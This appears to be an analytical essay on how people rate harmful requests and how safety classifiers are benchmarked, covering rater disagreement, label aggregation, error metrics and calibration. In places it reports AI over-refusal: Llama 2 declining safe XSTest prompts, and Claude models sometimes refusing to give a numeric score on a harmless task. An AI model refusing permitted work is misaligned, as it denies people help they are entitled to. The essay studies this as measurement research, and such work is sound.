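In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to collect such cases. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign to unmistakably harmful. For firearms, the mildest version is a question about the legal steps for buying a gun, one in the middle is about whether private sales are really untraceable, and the harshest is a request for a guide to smuggling. A search algorithm then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, with 64% from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two ends.

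One hundred people in the United States scored all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers set 0 as a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 as a question about how to traffic children across borders, and asked raters to use their own values and judgment in between. Scores tended to rise with the level the language model had aimed for, with a correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as one asking which objects academic papers most often mention in connection with self-harm. They had little trouble with clear cases, giving three plainly harmful prompts from another benchmark an average score of 92 and three plainly harmless ones an average of 7.

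Li and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in scores they could predict from features of the prompts and from traits of the raters. They report this as R², which is 0 if the predictions do no better than guessing the overall average and 1 if they are perfect. Prompt features, such as the kind of harm involved, gave an R² of 0.273. Rater traits, such as education and politics, gave 0.0232. This rose to 0.0686 when the researchers let traits interact, so that the effect of education could depend on a person's empathy, for example. The corresponding correlations between predicted and actual scores are roughly 0.52, 0.15 and 0.26.

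The three figures come from separate statistical models, so they can't be added together. A model that included all the predictors reached about 0.30, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation still comes from the prompts, because the list of features was incomplete. When the researchers replaced the list with numbers taken from a language model's activations, prompts alone reached 0.391. The rest is a mix of lasting differences between people that the questionnaires didn't capture, odd reactions to single prompts, and inattention. Each rater scored each prompt only once, so nobody can tell how much was settled opinion and how much was mood.

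Scores rose most with child harm, self-harm and criminal activity, and with basic rights and duties of fairness. Prompts with more likely psychological or social harm tended to score lower than prompts that matched them on the other features, though this doesn't mean raters consider psychological harm harmless. Two language models tagged the prompts with these features. One of them, SafetyAnalyst, lists the harmful actions and effects that a request could lead to. The result therefore also depends on how the models tagged the prompts.

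Raters who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation made no clear difference on their own, but some of them affected how much weight raters gave to particular harms. For example, white raters gave slightly more weight to child harm than other raters did. Raters who leaned towards power and authority, and away from concern for everyone's welfare, reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to child harm. These effects were tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations each.

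### Why a small share for traits doesn't make values unimportant

Values can strongly affect the scores even though the figure for raters' traits is only 0.0232, because that figure reflects only differences between raters. Suppose all 100 raters think that hurting a child is far worse than cheating an insurance company. That is a value judgment, but because they all share it, it appears in the statistics as an effect of the prompt. All the raters lived in the United States, so any value that nearly all Americans share would not show up in the figure for traits.

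The choice of prompts matters as well. If we ignore everything except differences between prompts and differences between raters, the raters' share of the variance is

$$\text{rater share} = \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{raters}}}$$

Suppose raters differ in overall harshness with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that $V_{\text{raters}}$ is 100. If the prompts range from weather to child trafficking, their average scores might have a standard deviation of 40 points. The raters' share is then 100/(100 + 1,600), or 6%. If every prompt is a borderline case and the averages have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the share is 100/(100 + 100), or 50%, even though the raters and their disagreements are the same. Li and colleagues similarly say that their design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation arises between prompts.

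A figure for traits alone also doesn't capture differences in priorities between raters who are equally harsh overall. If one rater is strict about drugs and relaxed about sex, and another is the reverse, they may have the same average score but disagree on about half the prompts.

A trait can predict raters' scores because of their beliefs about facts as well as their values. People who have been abused online may give higher scores because they care more about the victims, or because they have seen what strangers do with a home address and expect misuse more often, which is a belief about facts. The raters never gave probabilities, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

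### How well safety models predicted the scores

Li and colleagues held back 50 of the prompts and tested how closely various models predicted each person's scores on them. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and actual scores, in points out of 100.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, harmful or benign | 40.3 |
| WildGuard, probability | 36.4 |
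| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average scores | 36.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to the individual | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average scores | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the individual's own scores | 19.6 |

When the guard model WildGuard could only answer harmful or benign, it matched raters' scores less closely than random numbers did. Much of this error comes from the yes-or-no format. If a rater gives a prompt 50, a verdict counted as either 0 or 100 must be off by 50 points, while a random number is off by only 25 on average. Any yes-or-no classifier is therefore at a disadvantage on a set full of borderline prompts. WildGuard's probabilities did a little better, though still not well.

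Personalisation improved predictions more than anything else the researchers tried. GPT-4.1 barely improved when it was given the average scores for 100 other prompts, but its error fell to 19.6 when it was given the particular rater's scores for those prompts. So people's scores contain something stable and personal, which is evidence that not all disagreement comes from mood or carelessness.

How much of the disagreement comes from values is less certain. A rater who never moves the slider above 60 is easy to predict after a few examples, whatever that person believes. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 summarize each rater's values and predict scores from the summary alone, which gave an error of 23.3, worse than with the raw examples. They think the summaries missed some of what drives people's judgments. This could be values that are hard to put into words or habits in using the slider.

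Some of the chat models sometimes refused to predict a score, although the task required only a number. Claude Opus 4 refused in about 15% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 11%.

### Reasons outside the official categories

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 free-text comments from raters of AI-generated images, because scores don't show why a rater found something harmful. The 637 raters judged 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that had produced it. The task offered bias, sexual content and violence as the main kinds of harm. Commenting was optional and a third of the raters never did it, so the comments overrepresent raters who had something to add.

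In many comments, raters gave reasons that fit none of these categories. They described images as scary, sad or disgusting, including some they marked as not harmful. They also treated technical faults as harm. When the image generator had mangled a face, one rater could see "a bit of a distorted face" and another a sign of pain. One prompt was for red paint over a sleeping man, and 28 raters marked the resulting image as violent. Some of them knew it was supposed to be paint but thought other people would take it for blood.

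Raters were told to focus on the image, but many judged the prompt too. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". A classifier trained on these labels would be learning from a mix of judgments about images and judgments about prompts.

Wang and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found an image themselves and, separately, how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Every group gave higher scores for others. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, and Black raters 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between these two groups is 0.39 points on the first question but only 0.19 on the second. When a task doesn't specify whose harm counts, each rater has to decide, and some apparent disagreement may come from that.

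Women gave higher scores than men, and the gap between their scores for themselves and for others was smaller. The difference between men and women in the size of this gap hardly changed when the researchers removed the 350 images about sex or gender, so the fact that many of the sexual images showed women does not seem to explain it.

Members of a targeted group do not always want more content flagged than other raters do. For one image, whose prompt used a racial slur against Black people, all the Black raters chose "safe" and all the others chose "unsafe". The raters came from five ethnic groups, so a majority vote would have labeled the image "unsafe" and overruled every Black rater.

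### Raters in different countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidates and found eight safety datasets, including DICES, that record both where raters come from and their age, gender or ethnicity. They grouped the raters into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and one from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even after the researchers accounted for the other traits. Zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by less than 5% on average, but the caution about small shares applies here too.

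In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were ones that only one cultural group would call unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. In DICES, 107 conversations were unsafe only to raters from traditional, survival-minded countries, and 23 only to raters from secular, self-expressive ones.

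The 10% figure is rough. In most of the datasets, any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe, and a group needed only three raters. By my arithmetic, an item qualifies if all three raters in one group call it unsafe and one of three in the other group does, which could easily happen by chance. Most items had many more ratings, but the share fell to about 3% under a stricter threshold. The classification can also put very different countries into one group.

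Raters in different places may disagree because they know different things, as well as because they hold different values. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had local teams in six Asian countries write 6,448 prompts that combine a harmless question with a harmless picture. For example, a user might ask "Should I pack this?" next to a photo of an e-cigarette. In Singapore the correct answer involves the law, and a rater elsewhere who sees no problem may not know that law. In another prompt, the user asks about giving someone a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral", so the gift is taboo, although it can't injure anyone. The raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so they can rate the gift as safe but inappropriate. With a single label, they would have had to either call it unsafe or ignore the taboo.

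Disagreement within a country depends heavily on the question. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two native speakers in each country check its prompts. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt was natural or harmful, the two gave the same answer more than 92% of the time on average. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For ratings from 1 to 5 of how sensitive a topic was locally, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses averaged only 0.50. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human raters in five Indian languages. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts.

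Saakyan and colleagues tried using four language models in place of raters from other cultures. On the largest dataset, which had raters from all four cultural groups, none of the models reliably did better than always predicting "unsafe". The models were more useful for finding items on which cultures were likely to disagree, so that people could look at those first.

### Ten ratings, one label

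Most classifiers need one reference label per request, so someone has to combine the ratings. Suppose ten people rate "How do I pick a lock?" from 0 to 100 and give it 60, 60, 55, 55, 55, 55, 10, 5, 5 and 0.

| Rule for calling the request harmful | Outcome | Label |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the scores are above 50 | 6 of 10 | Harmful |
| At least two-thirds of the scores are above 50 | 6 of 10 | Benign |
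| The average score is above 50 | 36 | Benign |
| More than half the scores are above 0 | 9 of 10 | Harmful |

Suppose ten people score a request for harm from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 means harmful. If six people give 55 and four give scores near 0, a majority vote labels the request harmful, but the average labels it benign. The vote ignores how strongly people feel, since it treats a 55 the same as a 100. The average takes that into account but gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. If four people gave 100 and six gave 40, the vote would label the request benign and the average would label it harmful.

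Like a threshold, the rule for combining raters' labels can reflect which errors a developer considers worse. A developer who worries most about missed attacks might call a request harmful if three people in ten do. *XL-SafetyBench* went further and discarded any prompt that either of its two raters rejected in a yes-or-no check. This makes the remaining prompts more reliable as test items but removes some of the cases on which people disagree.

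Another option is to train the classifier to predict the proportion, 0.6. This preserves the split in the vote, but the number still isn't a probability of harm.

### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about whether to try to eliminate disagreement among raters. Those who see it as noise can point out that some raters misunderstand the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found examples in the DICES dataset. For each rater, they used a program to learn a few rules that predict the rater's labels, in the form "unsafe if the conversation contains X and Y". They then compared these rules with rules learned from experts' labels. They checked the method on two language models, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules showed the difference.

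The raters in DICES were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some called conversations unsafe because the user had written something vile, even when the chatbot had declined to join in. These labels don't show the raters' values about chatbots, and clearer instructions would presumably have prevented them.

Fairness is also a good reason to reduce disagreement among raters. If a company publishes a policy, its users can reasonably expect the same request to get the same answer, whichever rater labeled the training examples. Disagreement is also hard to learn from when there are few raters. If 40% of all potential raters would call a request harmful, a random panel of three, the minimum in AEGIS2.0, will still label it harmful by majority vote 35% of the time. Better instructions that bring raters closer together make such labels depend less on who is on the panel.

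One reason to treat disagreement as information is that it has a pattern. GPT-4.1 gained a lot from seeing a rater's earlier scores, and Black raters all differed from everyone else about the same picture, which wouldn't have happened if disagreement were only carelessness. Removing the disagreement can also make labels worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how UCLA researchers classified violence on television. Their raters agreed and applied the rules consistently, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result hardly any viewer would have accepted.

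Kraus and Kroll think the task determines whether a disagreement between labelers must involve a mistake. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may have understood it correctly, because the task requires them to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll recommend using short tasks, practice rounds and small trials to remove mistakes, and recording the disagreement that remains.

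This seems right to me, but it's hard to do, because many disagreements lie between a mistake and a difference in values. Some DICES raters called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a user who had said something false or hateful. The experts called such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a gap in the instructions, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough. A developer could add a sentence to settle it, and the raters would then agree more. But the developer would first have to decide whether a chatbot owes people a correction, which is a value judgment. Clearer instructions move such judgments from the raters to the written policy, where other people can at least criticise them.

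When groups of raters label a conversation differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about values or about facts. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, and those with less education tended to call it safe. The groups may have different views on whether a chatbot should give any medical advice, or they may just have different beliefs about coughs.

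To stop majority votes from erasing minority views, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each group's own rules to those of the majority and counting a conversation as unsafe if it breaks any of them. Because rules in their method can only make a conversation unsafe, never safe, adding more can only make the classifier stricter. The method would not have helped the Black raters who saw no harm in the picture that everyone else wanted to flag.

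Kraus and Kroll compared two guard models that a company was considering for a workplace assistant, using 7,795 questions that people had written for conversations about values or controversial topics. The models gave the same label 87% of the time, but only because both passed most questions. One flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. The researchers then showed 80 people a sample of 50 questions that only the stricter model had flagged, and asked whether answering them required an opinion or a personal value. The participants agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average they leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter model, although the participants never said whether the assistant should refuse to answer.

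### What a rating leaves out

Most surveys of this kind measure how much harm people think an answer could cause, not whether they think a chatbot should refuse to give it. Li and colleagues asked raters to assume that the assistant answers helpfully and accurately, to consider how the user might misuse the answer regardless of their stated reason, and to say how much harm it could cause. A safety classifier also has to account for how likely the misuse is, what an honest user would lose through a refusal, and whether the same information is widely available. Someone could give a question about household cleaners a harm rating of 40 because a poisonous gas can kill, and still be annoyed if a chatbot refused to answer it.

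Raters' scores also have no consequences for them or anyone else, even if they score a harmless prompt at 80 or a dangerous one at 10. This might make them more cautious than if they had to handle complaints about refusals, or less cautious than if they had to read about victims, but we can't tell which from the scores. They also had little time to think. Half of the participants finished in 65 minutes or less, so they spent an average of at most 26 seconds on each prompt, even if we ignore the 60 questions about themselves that they answered first.

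The prompts were single messages with no surrounding conversation. A human moderator can often see what the user wrote before and after, and sometimes whether the same person has tried other versions of the request. A rater who sees only "How do I pick a lock?" has to imagine who is asking. Two raters who imagine different people may give different scores, even if they would agree on how to treat an actual locksmith or burglar.

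## How classification errors are counted

To compare classifiers, developers run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of requests with a reference label for each, and count every verdict that differs from the label as an error. The label doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues list exchanges from two widely used datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard, that split the raters almost exactly in half. Each exchange still has a single label, so a verdict that matches the other half of the raters counts as much against a classifier as labeling a request for a bomb benign.

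### Safe prompts that look unsafe

A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test that contains only harmful prompts. Paul Röttger and colleagues designed *XSTest* (2023) to expose such models. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, which it should refuse. Some of the safe prompts use a violent word harmlessly. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to explain how to kill time as well as how to kill a neighbour.

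Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* outright and another 21.6% in part, according to Bocconi University. Its over-refusal rate was therefore either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. In these cases the model misreads the prompt, and the error is easy to recognise because hardly anyone would consider killing time harmful, whatever their values. Whether it is correct to refuse an unsafe prompt can depend more on values. The *XSTest* repository recommends refusing those prompts "for most applications", which implies that some applications should answer them.

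*OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if "a safe and plausible answer is possible". In one example, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could pose as a shop owner and ask the same question, so someone might agree that a safe answer exists and still want the model to refuse. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the main *OR-Bench* result was that, among 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The same pattern would appear if the models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones equally well but had different criteria for refusing.

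By 2026, researchers were using both sets mainly as parts of other tests. Artificial Analysis averages XSTest with two other datasets when it ranks guard models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses both sets to make harder prompts and searches for ones that a given model passes about half the time, because prompts that the model always passes reveal little about where its limit lies.

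*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. XSTest's unsafe prompts seem to be saturated even for small models. In a 2026 comparison of six such models, five flagged every unsafe prompt. The six flagged between 9% and 97% of the safe prompts, so those prompts still distinguish the models.

Weidener and colleagues extend the idea of contrasting prompts with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, in which the task stays the same and only the target changes. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human receptor in the first prompt, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and to a bacterial toxin in the third. Fixed rules, based partly on official lists of dangerous organisms, label these prompts benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively. The labels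 depend on the opinions of whoever compiled the lists, but not on those of raters.

### Seven datasets under one rule

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each has its own labels and format. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, therefore converted seven datasets to a single task, deciding whether to flag an item. Each dataset contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu tested six general-purpose language models on these items, then tested four guard models on most of the items. The six general-purpose models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, so the kinds of error matter more here than the exact rates.

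The word "flag" means different things in different datasets. In BeaverTails, it means that an exchange between a user and a chatbot falls into any of 14 categories of harm. In the Ethics dataset, it means that a described action is immoral. In ToxiGen, it means that people rated a statement about a social group at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. Hu discarded the ToxiGen statements rated 3, so the most doubtful ones could not count as errors.

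The table gives the results for the six models and for gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that Hu included for reference.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% |
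| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 86.4% |

When half the items are harmful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. Because it depends only on their sum, it can't show which error a model tends to make. The last two models in the table are less than a point apart in accuracy, but one misses twice as many harmful items as the other and flags half as many benign ones. Llama scored 53.6% by flagging nearly everything. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark on whether AI agents should go ahead with an action or hold back, a system that always goes ahead scores 52.8%.

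Extreme caution can't explain all of Llama's false alarms. By the formula from signal detection theory, its two error rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4, compared with 2.0 for Gemma, so it could barely distinguish harmful items from benign ones. The answer letters also affected the results. Answer (A) meant "flag" and answer (B) meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, and it still caught 97% of the unsafe prompts. OLMo changed in the opposite direction on the Ethics items. It had missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the moral ones, but after the swap it missed 2% and flagged 73%. A tendency to choose a particular letter, regardless of harm or how serious each kind of error is, would explain both results.

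The guard models flagged between 4% and 19% of benign items, compared with an average of 33% for the general models. Hu left Ethics out of this comparison because guard models aren't built to judge morality in general. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses may be correct under that policy. WildGuard missed the fewest, 10.9%, though its training data overlaps with one of the test datasets.

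### When harmful requests are rare

About half of Hu's items are harmful, but in ordinary traffic the share is usually far smaller. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier has a recall of 95% and flags 0.05% of benign requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 95 of the 595 flags are correct, or about 16%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $H$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate (the share of benign requests that the classifier flags),

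$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

The next table compares this classifier's scores on a balanced test with its scores on the rarer mix.

| Measure | Half of requests harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 16% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 99.95% |
| Accuracy if nothing is flagged | 50% | 99.99% |

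When harmful requests are rare, a classifier that flags nothing can be more accurate than one that catches most of them. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 95 of them along with 500 benign ones. It makes 505 errors, while a classifier that flags nothing makes 100. Only 16% of its flags are correct, and whether that precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person quickly checks each flagged request, reviewing 595 requests to find 95 harmful ones may be worthwhile when the harmful ones concern nerve agents. If each flag leads to a ban, the company bans people over 500 benign requests.

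Differences in the share of harmful prompts distort comparisons of F1 scores between benchmarks. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 score of 0.92 on XSTest and 0.70 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis gives the datasets equal weight in its average F1 score, but it also publishes recall and specificity (the share of safe content that a classifier lets through).

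Hu combined the two error rates into an expected cost per item:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items missed, $\pi$ is the share of all items that are harmful, and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error in most of the cases Hu tried. OLMo, which misses more than half of all harmful items, has the lowest when at most 10% of items are harmful and both errors count equally, and also when 1% are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad. In that last case, OLMo's weighted error is 0.15, while a system that flags nothing has a weighted error of $\pi\lambda$, or 0.10. Flagging nothing also beats OLMo in every other case where OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the models, so none of them is worth running in those cases, at least with its present threshold.

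### The value judgment in each measure

Each common measure gives the two errors some relative weight, even if nobody chose that weight on purpose.

| Measure | What it rewards | Judgment it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Few errors of any kind | Every error is equally bad |
| False positive rate | Few benign requests flagged | Only wrongly flagged users matter |
| F1 score | Many correct flags, few errors | A miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and correctly passing a benign request earns nothing |
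| Area under the curve | Higher scores for harmful requests than for benign ones | All false positive rates matter equally |
| Youden's J | A large gap between recall and false positive rate | A point of recall is worth a point of false positives |
| Cost-weighted error | A low total cost | Whatever weight someone has stated |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random benign one. This area doesn't depend on where a developer sets the threshold or on how rare harm is, so it is useful for studying what a classifier can distinguish. However, a company that will accept false alarms on at most 0.1% of benign requests uses only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. A classifier with a larger total area than another could still have lower recall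 in that range.

Youden's J is recall minus the false positive rate. It gives the two rates equal weight, so when only one request in 10,000 is harmful, missing a harmful request lowers J as much as 9,999 false alarms. Someone who thinks that ratio is absurdly high should not use J to choose a classifier, though someone worried about a pandemic may think it is too low.

Weidener and colleagues use J to show that a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it tells prompts apart. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of their 19 models, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, though it did not refuse dual-use prompts more often. In calculating J, Weidener and colleagues count refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, but those prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might serve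 as an antidote. A biologist who wants such work to go ahead could take a high J as a sign that the model obstructs it. The researchers also wrote 15 separate prompts that a model clearly should refuse, and three of the models refused them in only 1 of 75 attempts.

Researchers also choose which responses to count as refusals. In the same study, the refusal rate was 30.2% counting only direct refusals and deflections, 31.5% with off-topic, cut-off and empty responses added, and 47.3% with hedged partial answers added as well.

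### How the reference label decides the result

A change of labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s results for other companies' guard models, WildGuard has an F1 score of 89.4 out of 100 on prompts from Aegis, and Llama Guard 3 has 71.5. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 leads by 79.5 to 72.1. The Qwen team suspects that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe because the chat model will probably answer them safely, while others label them unsafe to stop them before they reach the model. Both policies are reasonable, but any verdict on a borderline prompt counts as an error under one of them.

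This disagreement raises Qwen3Guard's own average. The largest version has the highest average F1 score on English prompts in the comparison, 90.0, but the team calculated it by choosing the better of the strict and loose modes for each dataset. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. A company using the model has to choose a mode without knowing how a benchmark would label its traffic.

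The categories of harm in a test can affect a classifier's score more than borderline cases do. The Qwen team made a Chinese test set of politically sensitive prompts, on which the largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode and WildGuard scores 17.8. WildGuard's developers may not have trained it to treat such prompts as harmful. This is a likelier explanation than language alone, because WildGuard scores 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test set. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also finds that guard models' performance varies widely between categories of risk, which a single average would hide.

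Researchers sometimes score a classifier's verdicts on prompts against labels for responses, such as those in BeaverTails. *HoloAegis* (2026) measures how this affects one classifier's scores. For illegal acts, the area under the curve is 0.834 when the classifier reads the response and 0.798 when it reads only the prompt. For sexual content, the area is about 0.01 higher when it reads only the prompt, presumably because the prompt already reveals the topic.

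One remedy for inconsistent labels is to relabel all the data using a single list of categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) does this for 32,460 items from nine datasets, using several language models and human adjudicators to sort them into 15 categories. The new labels are more consistent, but they still reflect one group's judgment about what counts as harmful.

Language models increasingly write the labels too. The Qwen team labelled much of its training data by a vote among its own earlier models, whose labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against a sample labelled by people. Hu checked labels by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. The new labels mostly matched the originals. On Aegis, the two models' labels agreed much less with the dataset's (kappa 0.68 and 0.61) than with each other (0.91). The dataset may contain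 mistakes, or both models may apply a standard of harm that the Aegis raters did not. There were only 25 Aegis items, so the gap comes from a handful of cases.

### Audits of labelling mistakes

Developers who examine their classifiers' errors often conclude that the label was wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* classes 51.5% of 1,420 apparent failures as labelling mistakes, 45.6% as real errors and the rest as controversial. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes many false positives where the classifier's verdict seems easier to defend than the label. *CourtGuard* (2026) changed a label only if three people all agreed, and still overturned 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat.

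These audits are good evidence that the datasets contain many doubtful labels, but weaker evidence that the classifiers are better than their scores, because the developers checked only the labels their classifier disagreed with. Suppose a classifier agrees with 900 of 1,000 labels, and an audit of the other 100 finds that 50 are wrong. Correcting those 50 raises its measured accuracy from 90% to 95%. But if 5% of the 900 labels it agreed with are also wrong, its real accuracy is 90.5%. HaloGuard's developers call their corrected scores a conservative lower bound, which is true only if few of the unchecked labels are wrong.

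Error counts also depend on the standard used to judge the labels and on which labels are reviewed. HaloGuard's developers judged the labels by their own written policy, so some of the 51.5% may be cases in which the dataset's raters correctly applied a different policy. CourtGuard's auditors reviewed only items that the classifier had flagged as harmful but the dataset had labeled benign, so their corrections could only make the dataset stricter.

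### Calibration against the labels

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% match the reference labels. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that match the labels, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

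$B_m$ is the set of verdicts in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error for nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Most of the models were overconfident, with many verdicts above 90% confidence. Even WildGuard, which had the lowest average error on prompts, was off by 14.4 percentage points. On jailbreak prompts, its F1 score was 92.8 but its calibration error was 34.9 points, so a good F1 score doesn't guarantee trustworthy probabilities.

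Hu found the same overconfidence in the six general models. On average, they gave their verdicts a probability of 94% and were right 74% of the time. Temperature scaling reduces the overconfidence by dividing the logarithm of the odds that an item is harmful by a number, $T$, set separately for each model. For Llama, the best $T$ was 9.0, which turns a probability of 99% into about 62%. Scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the six models. It changed no labels, because dividing the log odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%.

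The correction would change the labels for a customer with a different threshold. Someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything above 10%. A request that Llama scores at 1% passes before the correction, but its corrected score is about 38%, so it is flagged. A threshold based on how bad each error is only works if the scores match how often requests are actually harmful, so poor calibration can produce labels that conflict with a customer's values even if the customer has stated them precisely.

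Rescaling can't help a model distinguish harmful items from benign ones. Before any correction, OLMo's calibration error was 0.127, almost the lowest of the six models, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Rescaling also doesn't change which of a model's verdicts have the lowest confidence, which matters if people review those. When Hu set aside the least confident half, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

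The correction also depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the data. Hu fitted $T$ to data that was about half harmful. If only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, and the harmful and benign requests otherwise resemble those in the test, a calibrated 50% probability of harm on the test corresponds to 0.01% in real traffic. A customer who uses the test probabilities unchanged will therefore flag far too many requests.

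Even perfect calibration shows only that a classifier's probabilities match the reference labels. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 requests a 90% chance of being harmful, and raters label 90 of them harmful. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on those requests, but if more permissive raters labeled only 60 of them harmful, the same scores would be off by 30 points. A similar difference in labels may explain WildGuard's results in the study by Liu and colleagues. Its calibration error was 5.0 points on XSTest, whose labels are rarely disputed, and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose labels the Qwen team considers more permissive than WildGuard's verdicts.

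## Experiments that change the values or the wording

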